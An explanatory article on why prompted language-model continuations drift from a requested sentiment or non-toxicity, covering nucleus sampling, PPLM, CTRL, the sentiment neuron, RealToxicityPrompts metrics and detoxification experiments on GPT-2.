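# Toxicity and Sentiment in Prompted Language-Model Text: Why Continuations Drift from the Requested Attribute

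## Prompts, continuations and attributes

A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a piece of text. A user supplies an opening, called the prompt, and the program extends it with new text, called the continuation. Chatbots and writing assistants both work this way.

People who use language models usually want the continuation to have a particular property. A shop wants polite answers from its chatbot, and a novelist may want a gloomy scene. Researchers call such a property an attribute, and two recur throughout the research: the absence of toxicity, and a positive or negative sentiment. Early models did not reliably maintain either, and some prompts still change the tone of current models. Tests with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of openings from web text, showed that a harmless-looking opening can lead to an insult. A review that starts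 out positive can also turn negative. Drift is any departure of the continuation from the requested attribute, whether it appears in the first word or develops gradually as the text grows.

### One token at a time

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would follow the text so far. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) gave an example in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, using the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

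To produce text, the program picks one token, attaches it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the next round of the example gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, a rule of probability theory known as the chain rule:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, x₁ to xₙ are its tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of "all the" after that opening is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The formula does not set a tone for the text as a whole. Each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, so a negative adjective in the first sentence becomes part of the context for every later sentence.

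The text also depends on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Most systems sample instead, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates sampling with a line from 0 to 1 on which each word occupies a stretch as long as its probability. For the four words above, a random number below 0.44 selects "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 selects "the", one between 0.77 and 0.92 selects "your", and anything higher selects "that". Two runs can select different words, after which their contexts differ and so do all the probabilities that follow. With only ten usable tokens at each step, a continuation of 20 tokens could go 10²⁰ ways.

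Researchers judge a model on a batch of continuations per prompt, usually 25. If one continuation in twenty is toxic and the draws are independent, a user who asks once has a 5% chance of seeing a toxic text, but a batch of 25 has a 1 − 0.95²⁵ chance, about 72%, of containing at least one.

Greedy decoding and sampling from the full distribution both produce bad prose. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages with each method. Under greedy decoding, 74% of the passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.3% of human texts. Sampling from the full distribution avoided loops but produced nonsense, such as a passage about stranded whales that mentioned an animal called the "umidauda". The nonsense comes from the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very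 unlikely but together have enough probability that some are sampled regularly.

One remedy is temperature, a number that divides all the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the toy example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. Holtzman and colleagues proposed another remedy, nucleus sampling, which cuts off the tail. The program keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and samples from the set. With p = 0.9, the toy example keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities total 0.92, and drops "that". The probability of "all" becomes 0.44 / 0.92, or 0.48. The set is larger when more tokens are plausible. The evidence for nucleus sampling was at first empirical. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious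 Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could truly occur in that place.

Nucleus sampling, usually with p = 0.9, became a standard setting in toxicity research. It removes unlikely tokens whether or not they are toxic, so an insult that the prompt makes likely stays in the nucleus.

### From p(x) to p(x | a)

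A model trained only to predict text, a base model, supplies p(x), the probability of a text. A user who wants a positive review needs p(x | a), the probability of a text given that it has the attribute a. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) × p(x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The term p(a | x) is the probability that a given text x has the attribute a, which a classifier can estimate. We can therefore reweight the texts the model would write anyway by how well each fits the request. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) based their method, PPLM, on this formula in *Plug and Play Language Models*. When they steered a mid-sized GPT-2 towards negative sentiment, it continued the opening "The potato" by calling the potato a bad idea that can even kill you. With positive steering, it wrote a cheerful introduction to a recipe for potato chips.

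An invented example shows how much the result depends on things other than the request. The request is for a positive review, the prompt is "The soup arrived cold and the waiter", and the only possible next words are "smiled" and "shrugged". A classifier puts the chance that the review is positive at 0.8 after "smiled" and 0.1 after "shrugged". A second version of the prompt replaces "cold" with "hot".

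| Prompt | Next word | Model alone | Chance of a positive review | With the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup arrived cold and the waiter | smiled | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| | shrugged | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| The soup arrived hot and the waiter | smiled | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| | shrugged | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The request more than doubles the chance that the waiter smiles after the cold soup. The wording of the prompt still matters, because it set the starting probability of 0.30. The outcome is also random, so in nearly a quarter of the draws the waiter shrugs and the model must continue from there.

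Real systems cannot compute this sum exactly, because they cannot list and score every possible text. An attribute is a property of the finished text, but the program chooses one token at a time, so any method that steers during generation must estimate the attribute from the few words generated so far.

Most chatbot users request an attribute in words, such as "Give me a kind review", rather than using a classifier, and the request becomes part of the model's context. A company can do the same through a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places, unseen, before the user's text. The model then computes the probability of a text given the request and the prompt, which is not the same as p(x | a). The two agree only to the extent that the model has learned in training that text with the attribute follows such a request. A base model may just as well continue "Give me a kind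 review" as if it were the first line of a forum thread in which somebody answers rudely. Developers narrow the gap with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and fitting responses.

### Toxicity and sentiment

Most toxicity figures in this research come from Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service was meant for comment sections. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, explains that the software scores a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, sexually explicit language and attacks on identity. Its last day will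 be 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

A toxicity score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that readers would find a text toxic, not how bad the text is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scored 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.5, but not necessarily more severe. A mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Welbl and colleagues add that judgements of toxicity vary with the reader's cultural background and with context, such as sarcasm, and that the definition leaves out other harms. A model that politely repeats a stereotype therefore gets a low score.

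Sentiment is a simpler notion. In *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it as the positive or negative orientation that a writer expresses toward some object. One of their examples is a restaurant review that describes "awful pizza and ridiculously overpriced" food. The review is clearly negative, but it attacks nobody and is unlikely to drive a reader out of a discussion. Positive text can also be toxic, since people sometimes swear in delight. Making a model's output more positive therefore does not necessarily make it safe, and a method that removes toxicity should still allow negative reviews.

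### Perplexity and KL divergence

A steered model may produce text that has the requested attribute but is otherwise poor, so experiments also need a measure of quality. The usual one is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. It equals the probability the model assigns to the whole text, raised to the power −1/N, where N is the number of tokens. This is roughly the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty at each step.

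Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its perplexity is lower, at 1.89, because it assigns the text a higher probability, 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or 0.041.

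Low perplexity is a good sign when a model is predicting human writing, but it is ambiguous when the model generated the text. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human text, 22.73 for text sampled from the full distribution, and 1.50 for greedy text, most of which was stuck in loops. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 gave 13.13, close to the human figure. Generated text should aim for human-like perplexity because people do not write by choosing the most predictable word. Perplexity also depends on which model does the scoring, so values from different experiments are not directly comparable.

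Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each option's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. In the cold soup example, the request for praise moved the probabilities from 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.77 and 0.23, a KL divergence of 0.48. With the hot soup, the same request moved them from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.99 and 0.01, a divergence of 0.06. By this measure, the request moved the model nearly eight times as far from its ordinary behaviour after the bad opening as after the good one.

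A language model's fluency comes from its ordinary behaviour, so steering it far from that behaviour can make its text less fluent. Dathathri and colleagues therefore included a KL divergence penalty in PPLM, which discourages each update towards the requested attribute from moving too far from the original model.

### Four kinds of failure

A continuation may lack the requested attribute because of its prompt. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2 Large towards positive sentiment using two other models, one trained on positive film reviews and one on negative ones. They tested the method on neutral prompts, which plain GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, and on negative prompts, chosen because plain GPT-2 continued them negatively. The control strength (the setting for how hard a method pushes) was the same for both groups. A classifier judged 94% of the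 continuations positive after neutral prompts and 36% after negative ones. These were gains over plain GPT-2 of 44 and 36 percentage points, so the method still worked on the negative prompts but started from a lower baseline.

A weak control signal, by contrast, fails even on neutral prompts. In the same experiment, PPLM reached 53% on these prompts, compared with 50% for unsteered GPT-2. A signal can also start strong and weaken as the continuation gets longer. Toxicity tests have commonly stopped after 20 tokens, which is too early to detect much of this weakening.

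Dathathri and colleagues warn that increasing the control strength without any constraint soon produces text that satisfies the classifier but makes no sense to a reader. The classifier learned from human writing and has no sound basis for judging gibberish. Perplexity usually exposes this breakdown, but not when the text collapses into a loop. Text can also degrade when the control has little effect. In the test by Liu and colleagues, PPLM gained three points but had a perplexity of 142, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2.

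Classifiers sometimes score harmless continuations as toxic. Welbl and colleagues note that stopping generation after a fixed number of tokens can cut "assume" down to "ass", which sets off the toxicity classifier. Words such as "gay" can also raise the score of a friendly sentence, because they appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments used to train classifiers. Researchers had documented that bias by 2018, and it distorts comparisons between methods as well as scores for single texts. A method that merely avoids the word "gay" will appear to make the model less toxic, and human readers are needed to distinguish this from a real reduction in toxicity.

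## 2017 to 2019: the first methods for requesting a sentiment or style

Early language models had no setting for tone, so a user could only write an opening in the desired tone and hope the model would continue it. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tried to control tone first by setting a single number inside the model, then by labeling the training text, and finally by attaching a small classifier to an already trained model.

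### A single unit that tracked sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one character. After each byte, the network updated the values of its 4,096 units, which together summarized the text so far, and used them to predict the next byte.

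The researchers gave the model no sentiment labels but suspected that its summary contained information about sentiment. They trained a simple classifier on the summary and found that it relied on very few units, especially one. A cut-off on that unit's value sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. A reviewer's opinion affects many words in a review, which may be why including it in the summary helps the model predict the text.

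The unit also affected what the model wrote. Radford and colleagues held its value at either −1 or 1, the ends of its range, throughout generation. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), called this a "direct dial" for sentiment. With the unit fixed to positive, the model praised a hammock as the best ever. Fixed to negative, it called a purchase a waste of time and money, but it also described a crib attachment as a "great little item" before complaining that it was hard to fit. All the negative samples contained some criticism, but some also contained praise. Radford and colleagues suggested that the training data might be responsible because it contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published samples but did not count how often the method worked.

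Another possible explanation for the mixed reviews is that the model stored sentiment in more than one place. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the sentiment unit and retrained the classifier. On sentences from film reviews, its accuracy was 91.9% without the unit, 91.8% with all the units and 88.5% with the sentiment unit alone. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets were more accurate than the sentiment unit. Overwriting one unit therefore left a good deal of information about sentiment untouched. They tested classification, not writing, so this explanation is a guess.

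They also found that the summary depended heavily on the latest words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence cut the classifier's accuracy to 52%. A word of praise could presumably shift the summary in the same way during generation, which is a reason to hold the unit fixed at every step instead of setting it once. Researchers who later steered larger models by changing their internal activations have usually changed many units together.

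### Labels in the training text

Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, trained a network with the requested properties as input. They labelled 2.8 million sentences from film reviews with six properties, including sentiment, length and whether the writer used a personal voice. The network received the labels again with every word, so the request remained in its input as the sentence grew.

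To see how much the model relied on each label, they gave it real sentences with a wrong label and measured the rise in perplexity. With correct labels, the perplexity was 23.3. Reversing the label for personal voice raised it to 27.5, but swapping positive and negative raised it only to 24.3. The sentiment labels were also less reliable than the personal voice labels, because each sentence was given the score of its whole review, and a favourable review can contain critical sentences.

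In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) used a classifier to train a model to produce sentences with a requested sentiment or tense. The classifier evaluated the model's sentences during training, and the training procedure adjusted the model until the classifier detected the requested attribute. A sampled word is an all-or-nothing choice, so the procedure cannot calculate from it how a slight change to the model would alter the classifier's output. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the classifier the probabilities of all the possible words instead of the one word sampled. PPLM later used the same technique.

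The largest of these projects was CTRL, from the software company Salesforce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters, at that time the largest that anyone had released publicly, on 140 gigabytes of text. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a control code at the front of each to show where it came from. Wikipedia articles had the code "Wikipedia", Amazon reviews had "Reviews", and stories from a Reddit forum had "Horror". The training was otherwise ordinary next-token prediction, with the code c as part of the context:

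p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

A user of CTRL places a code before the prompt. This code is an early example of a control prefix, which is a set of words or learned vectors placed before a prompt to request an attribute. Given the code "Horror" and the prompt "A knife", CTRL wrote a scene with a scream and a weeping spider. Given "Reviews" and the same prompt, it wrote a four-star review saying the knife did its job well.

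The user requests a sentiment by adding a star rating. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case. In both samples, the model finished the review and began another, writing the new rating line itself. It happened to repeat the requested rating each time, but from then on the sentiment depended on the model's own output as well as the user's request.

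Keskar and colleagues also used the codes to infer where a text came from, ranking its likely sources with Bayes' rule. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. So even punctuation in a prompt can be evidence about the kind of text that should follow.

Control codes have a drawback, which is that developers must choose them before training. Most of CTRL's codes name a source rather than an attribute. The only codes for sentiment are star ratings, which the model learned from product reviews, so there is no code for a cheerful news report. There is also no code for non-toxic text, because web pages do not come with that label. Adding a code requires labelled text and more training, and the original training run took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips. *Topical Language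 Generation using Transformers* (2021) describes the model's text as high quality but also criticises the model for being limited to the codes in its dataset.

### How PPLM steers a finished model

Dathathri and colleagues designed PPLM to add an attribute without retraining the language model. Its formula, p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) × p(x), requires only an existing model for p(x) and a small classifier for p(a | x). PPLM adjusts the model's internal state before it generates each token. The simplest way to apply the formula would be to generate texts and discard those that fail the classifier's check, but Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019) explain in *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* that this can take exponentially long when few texts have the attribute.

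The language model was the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The sentiment classifier had only about 1,000 parameters per class, because its input was GPT-2's internal representation, averaged over the tokens, rather than raw text.

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at each layer. To predict the next token, it uses the keys to assign a weight to each earlier token, then combines the values according to those weights. Software caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. The earlier text influences the next token only through this cache, so changing the cache changes that influence without changing the text.

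For each new token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. In the forward pass, GPT-2 computes probabilities for the next token, and the classifier estimates how likely the extended text is to have the attribute. PPLM has not yet chosen the token, so the classifier works from an average of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.
2. In the backward pass, the program calculates how small changes to the cached keys and values would raise the classifier's estimate, and shifts the cache in that direction. It usually makes 3 to 10 such updates.
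3. GPT-2 computes the probabilities again from the altered cache.
4. The program combines these probabilities with those of the unmodified model and samples a token.

The update in step 2 has this form:

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

H is the cached keys and values, and ΔH is the total change to them, which starts at zero. The gradient g is the direction in which the classifier's estimate rises fastest, and ‖g‖ is its length. Dividing g by ‖g‖ raised to the power γ keeps the steps from varying too much in size. The step size α is the control strength, and setting it to zero leaves GPT-2 unchanged.

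### Why the text needs two safeguards

Madotto and colleagues note that optimising only for positivity can produce text such as "great great great great great". PPLM therefore uses two methods to keep its text close to what the original model would produce.

A KL divergence penalty compares the steered and original next-token probabilities. It has a weight of 0.01 and acts on the cache.

The other is the mixture in step 4, a weighted geometric mean, which acts only on the choice of the current token:

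final probability ∝ (steered probability)^w × (original probability)^(1 − w)

Dathathri and colleagues set w between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the steered model gives "great" a probability of 0.90, and treat all other words as a single alternative. If the original model gave "great" a probability of 0.01, setting w to 0.9 gives a final probability of 0.82. If the original probability was one in a million, the final probability is still 0.64 because the steering is so strong. The mean lowers a word's probability more when its original probability is lower.

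Text steered by PPLM can suddenly lose fluency when the control strength passes a critical value, a failure called attribute collapse. Dathathri and colleagues demonstrated it with a version of PPLM that replaces the classifier with a list of topic words and raises their combined probability. They steered "The potato" towards science at increasing strengths. At 0.04 the model produced grammatical, if dubious, sentences about the potato's molecular structure. At 0.05 it began a sentence about laboratories and then repeated the word "experiment", which was on the list. Other samples collapsed at 0.03, so the critical value varies from one text to another.

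Stopping the updates after 20 tokens fixed one of those samples. *PPLM*, the code guide by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), also recommends a smaller step size, a heavier KL penalty or a larger share for the original model. All of these weaken the steering, so the user has to give up some of the requested attribute to get readable text.

### The sentiment experiment

Dathathri and colleagues tested sentiment on 15 short openings, such as "The lake", "The painting" and "Once upon a time". For each opening, they generated three positive and three negative texts with every version of their method. Human raters compared texts in pairs and chose the one that better fitted the requested sentiment, or answered "both" or "neither". They also rated fluency from 1 to 5. A separate classifier, trained on other film reviews, provided an automatic check.

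| Method | Requested sentiment, human raters | Requested sentiment, classifier | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of ten | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| PPLM | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of ten | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 3.29 |
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 37.4 | 3.54 |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% | 31.7 | 3.67 |

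"Best of ten" means the program generated ten texts, discarded the repetitive ones and kept the one that PPLM's sentiment classifier scored highest. This selection improved plain GPT-2's results as much as steering did. PPLM's best result used both selection and steering, so the program had to generate ten texts and make ten updates for every token.

Steering with PPLM also made the text less fluent. Without selection, the human fluency rating fell from 3.54 for plain GPT-2 to 2.79, although perplexity hardly changed. Selection recovered about two-thirds of the drop.

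CTRL matched PPLM on sentiment and was slightly more fluent, but it had over four times as many parameters and its rating codes suited the task. Its near-perfect score from the classifier may be partly because it wrote reviews, the kind of text the classifier was trained on. Weighted decoding, which multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate without changing the cache, did no better than plain GPT-2. A GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had trained with rewards for positive text also did worse than PPLM in human ratings.

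The samples are small, and CTRL's figures come from 30 texts. Raters compared CTRL and weighted decoding only with PPLM's best-of-ten texts, so the percentages for those two methods are not strictly comparable with the others.

Dathathri and colleagues also tried a few openings that contradicted the requested sentiment, with the steering at two or three times its usual strength. When steered towards positive sentiment, the model continued "My dog died" with a tribute to a 92-year-old legend of Virginia, including the line "He is gone and I am so thankful for him!" The passage is positive but makes little sense. For example, the dog's doctor is also the narrator's husband. These were single, unrated examples.

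### The detoxification experiment

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and used it to shift the language model's cached activations away from toxicity. They did not generate several texts and select among them, so any change in toxicity came from this shift.

Most of the test used adversarial triggers, which are mostly meaningless strings of words and fragments that a search program had found to make GPT-2 produce racist text. For each of ten triggers, the researchers generated 50 texts without PPLM and 50 with it, and four volunteers labelled them. PPLM reduced the number of toxic texts from 318 out of 500 (63.6%) to 23 (4.6%). For three ordinary openings, each the name of an ethnic or religious group, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

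The large reduction in toxicity is real, but it was measured on inputs that hardly anyone would type by accident. The volunteers judged only whether the steered texts were toxic, not whether they still made sense. Readers could not check this themselves because the researchers withheld the samples to avoid causing offence.

### Short texts and few prompts

None of these projects measured how long a requested attribute lasts. Ficler and Goldberg generated single sentences, and Hu and colleagues worked with sentences of at most 16 words. The example commands in the PPLM guide produce 50 tokens. Keskar and colleagues reported that CTRL could write past the length of its training sequences, but they did not report whether the requested rating still showed past that point. Dathathri and colleagues steered some longer stories, but they supplied fixed phrases such as "But, one day" and "Until, finally"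 and the model filled the gaps, so each stretch of steered text was short.

PPLM's rated experiments on sentiment and toxicity also used few prompts, only 18 ordinary openings in total. The 15 for sentiment were bland phrases that did little to steer the model away from the requested sentiment. Nobody had yet taken thousands of sentences from real web pages and counted how often a model continued them with toxic text.

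## 2020: how often ordinary prompts lead to toxic text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often prompts lead to toxic text, using about 100,000 openings of real sentences from the web. Given 25 attempts at each harmless-looking opening, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic text for almost half of them. This figure needs some care, because a single attempt was much less likely to be toxic and the openings were not a random sample of the web. The prompt collection of the same name became the standard test of toxicity in prompted text, and researchers still use it in 2026.

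### Choosing the prompts

The sentences came from OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million English web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored the sentences with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 scale. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt and kept the second for comparison. After they removed non-English text and very long prompts, 77,272 prompts scored below 0.5, which they counted as non-toxic, and 21,744 scored 0.5 or more. The prompts average about 12 tokens.

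They sampled evenly because toxic text is rare online, and a random sample would have contained little of it. But sampling evenly also affects the non-toxic prompts. Half of the sampled sentences scored as toxic, but fewer than a quarter of the prompts did, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must be the first half of a sentence that scored as toxic when complete. Only about 2% of whole documents in OpenWebText are toxic. The prompts are real text, but the sentences they come from turn toxic far more often than random sentences from the web would.

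*GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, points to the same effect. It notes that the human-written second halves are fairly toxic even after harmless first halves, and attributes this to how Gehman and colleagues sampled the sentences.

### The two metrics

For each prompt, Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and scored each with Perspective API. They reported expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

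An invented example with three prompts and four continuations each shows how the two work:

| Prompt | Toxicity scores | Highest score | At least one toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| C | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6. The toxicity probability is two out of three, or 0.67, although only five of the twelve continuations (42%) are toxic. Prompt A, with one toxic continuation, counts as much as prompt C, with four.

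Both metrics describe the worst text in a batch of 25. That suits a developer whose product will answer similar prompts thousands of times, but it also means that one classifier error can change the result for the whole batch. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 0.22. Three of the researchers checked Perspective API by judging 100 GPT-2 texts. Their judgments matched its labels on 80% of these texts, compared with 88% for 100 web documents.

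### Results for five models

Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1 (trained on books), the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), and CTRL with two control codes, one for web links and one for Wikipedia. They tested GPT-3 without OpenAI's content filter, according to the project's website from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
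|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web links | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

GPT-3 was about 1,400 times the size of this GPT-2, and its scores were almost the same. The training text seems to have mattered more than size. GPT-1 had the highest scores, and when the researchers scored 100,000 random sentences from its training books, 9.1% were toxic. Some of these were angry dialogue from novels.

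The two CTRL rows compare the influence of a control code with that of a prompt. Gehman and colleagues describe the Wikipedia version as trained only on Wikipedia, but both rows come from the same model. With only the Wikipedia code as input, the model's worst texts were clearly less toxic than those of the other models. Adding a non-toxic prompt of about a dozen words after the code removed most of this benefit, and the toxicity probability was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the web code.

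### From 25 attempts to one

A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that GPT-2 answers a harmless prompt with toxic text half the time. Suppose that every non-toxic prompt carries the same risk q of a toxic continuation. The chance of at least one in 25 is then

1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.48

so q = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) = 0.026, or 2.6% per continuation. For toxic prompts, with a toxicity probability of 0.88, the same sum gives 8.1%.

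The 2.6% is a minimum, because prompts do not all carry the same risk and unequal risks make the true average higher. If half of the prompts have a risk of 0.5% and the other half a risk of 7.1%, the toxicity probability is still 0.48, but the average risk is 3.8%. The metric misses this difference because it counts a risky prompt only once, even if the prompt produces three or four toxic continuations in a batch.

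The conversion is exact when GPT-2 generates text with no prompt, because every text then starts from the same point. Its toxicity probability without a prompt was 0.33, or 1.6% per text. So the "non-toxic" prompts made toxic text more likely than no prompt did, as we would expect if many of them are the first halves of toxic sentences.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) measured the rate directly in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* by generating one continuation per prompt. They used the same small GPT-2 and the same sampling settings, and 4.2% of the continuations, or about one in 24, were toxic. They call the prompts non-toxic, but their description of the data mentions some toxic ones. If their selection had the same mixture as the full collection, the equal-risk calculations above would give a rate of at least 3.8%. If all the prompts were non-toxic,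 4.2% would be consistent with risks that vary a good deal from prompt to prompt.

### Harmless openings with a predictable ending

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher. For 327 of these prompts, every detoxified version of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues tried did too.

Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "So, I'm starting to think she's full", which has few possible endings in English. GPT-1 once continued it with "of it", in a text that scored 0.07, and another time with the coarser version, in a text that scored 0.97. Two other prompts break off after "someone being an" and "called me".

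In each of these cases, the prompt stops mid-sentence, just before the word that may offend. The prompt gets a low score because the classifier rates only the words that are there, but a good model of English has learned which words usually come next. A quotation mark probably works in a similar way, since it signals that speech will follow, and people swear more in speech than journalists do in their own sentences. Gehman and colleagues found these patterns by reading the prompts but did not count them, so their work doesn't show what share of the hard prompts the patterns explain.

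They did measure a more general tendency to copy. GPT-2 wrote more swear words after prompts that contained more of them (a correlation of 0.17), and it was more likely to mention a minority group after prompts that mentioned one (0.13). Both correlations are weak, so copying accounts for only a small part of how the output differed between prompts.

### Toxic text in the training data

Gehman and colleagues then looked for the source of the toxicity. They scored OpenWebText and GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI had gathered from Reddit links in much the same way. About 2.1% of OpenWebText documents were toxic, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's, even though OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit communities.

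OpenWebText lists the web address of each document, so the researchers could trace their sources. News sites rated poorly for factual accuracy had a larger share of toxic articles than reliable sites. At least 212,000 documents, or 3%, had been linked in communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined (hid from ordinary browsing). OpenAI's collection doesn't list addresses, but by matching near-identical documents, the researchers found that it contains at least 63,000 documents linked in such communities, including about 40,000 from The_Donald, a quarantined forum.

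These figures show that GPT-2's training data contained toxic text, but not that this text caused the toxic continuations. Once the toxicity probability of 0.48 is converted to a rate per text, 4.3% no longer seems too low to explain it. Better evidence of a cause comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed GPT-2's training data.

### Attempts to detoxify GPT-2

In that experiment, Gehman and colleagues took the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, about 150,000 documents, and trained GPT-2 on them for three more rounds, a technique called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). They trained a second copy on the most toxic 2%. The clean documents lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23, and the toxic ones raised it to 0.77. The two copies differed only in this added training text, so the difference in their toxicity must come from it. The measured improvement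 may be somewhat overstated, because Perspective API both selected the clean documents and scored the results.

The extra training did little harm to the model's general ability. Its perplexity on held-out web text rose from 18.0 to 18.6.

The researchers also tried a control token in the style of CTRL. They put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" label before each document in a random sample of OpenWebText, continued training the model on that sample, and put the "nontoxic" label before every test prompt. This barely helped, with a toxicity probability of 0.44. The random sampling is a likely reason. If about 2% of the sampled documents were toxic, as in OpenWebText as a whole, the other 98% had the "nontoxic" label, so it provided almost no information. The clean-text method trained only on the least toxic documents.

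A third method, a word filter, set the probability of every word on a public list of swear words and slurs to zero, including words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. The toxicity probability fell only to 0.43, so most of the prompts that had led to toxic text still did so without any of the listed words. When the filter blocks one word, the model can still form an insult from the next most probable words. A related method, vocabulary shifting, learned how strongly each token is associated with toxicity and raised the scores of the harmless ones, which lowered the toxicity probability to 0.39.

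PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state before each token, had the lowest figure, 0.17. The last column of the table converts each result on non-toxic prompts to a risk per continuation, assuming all prompts are equally risky.

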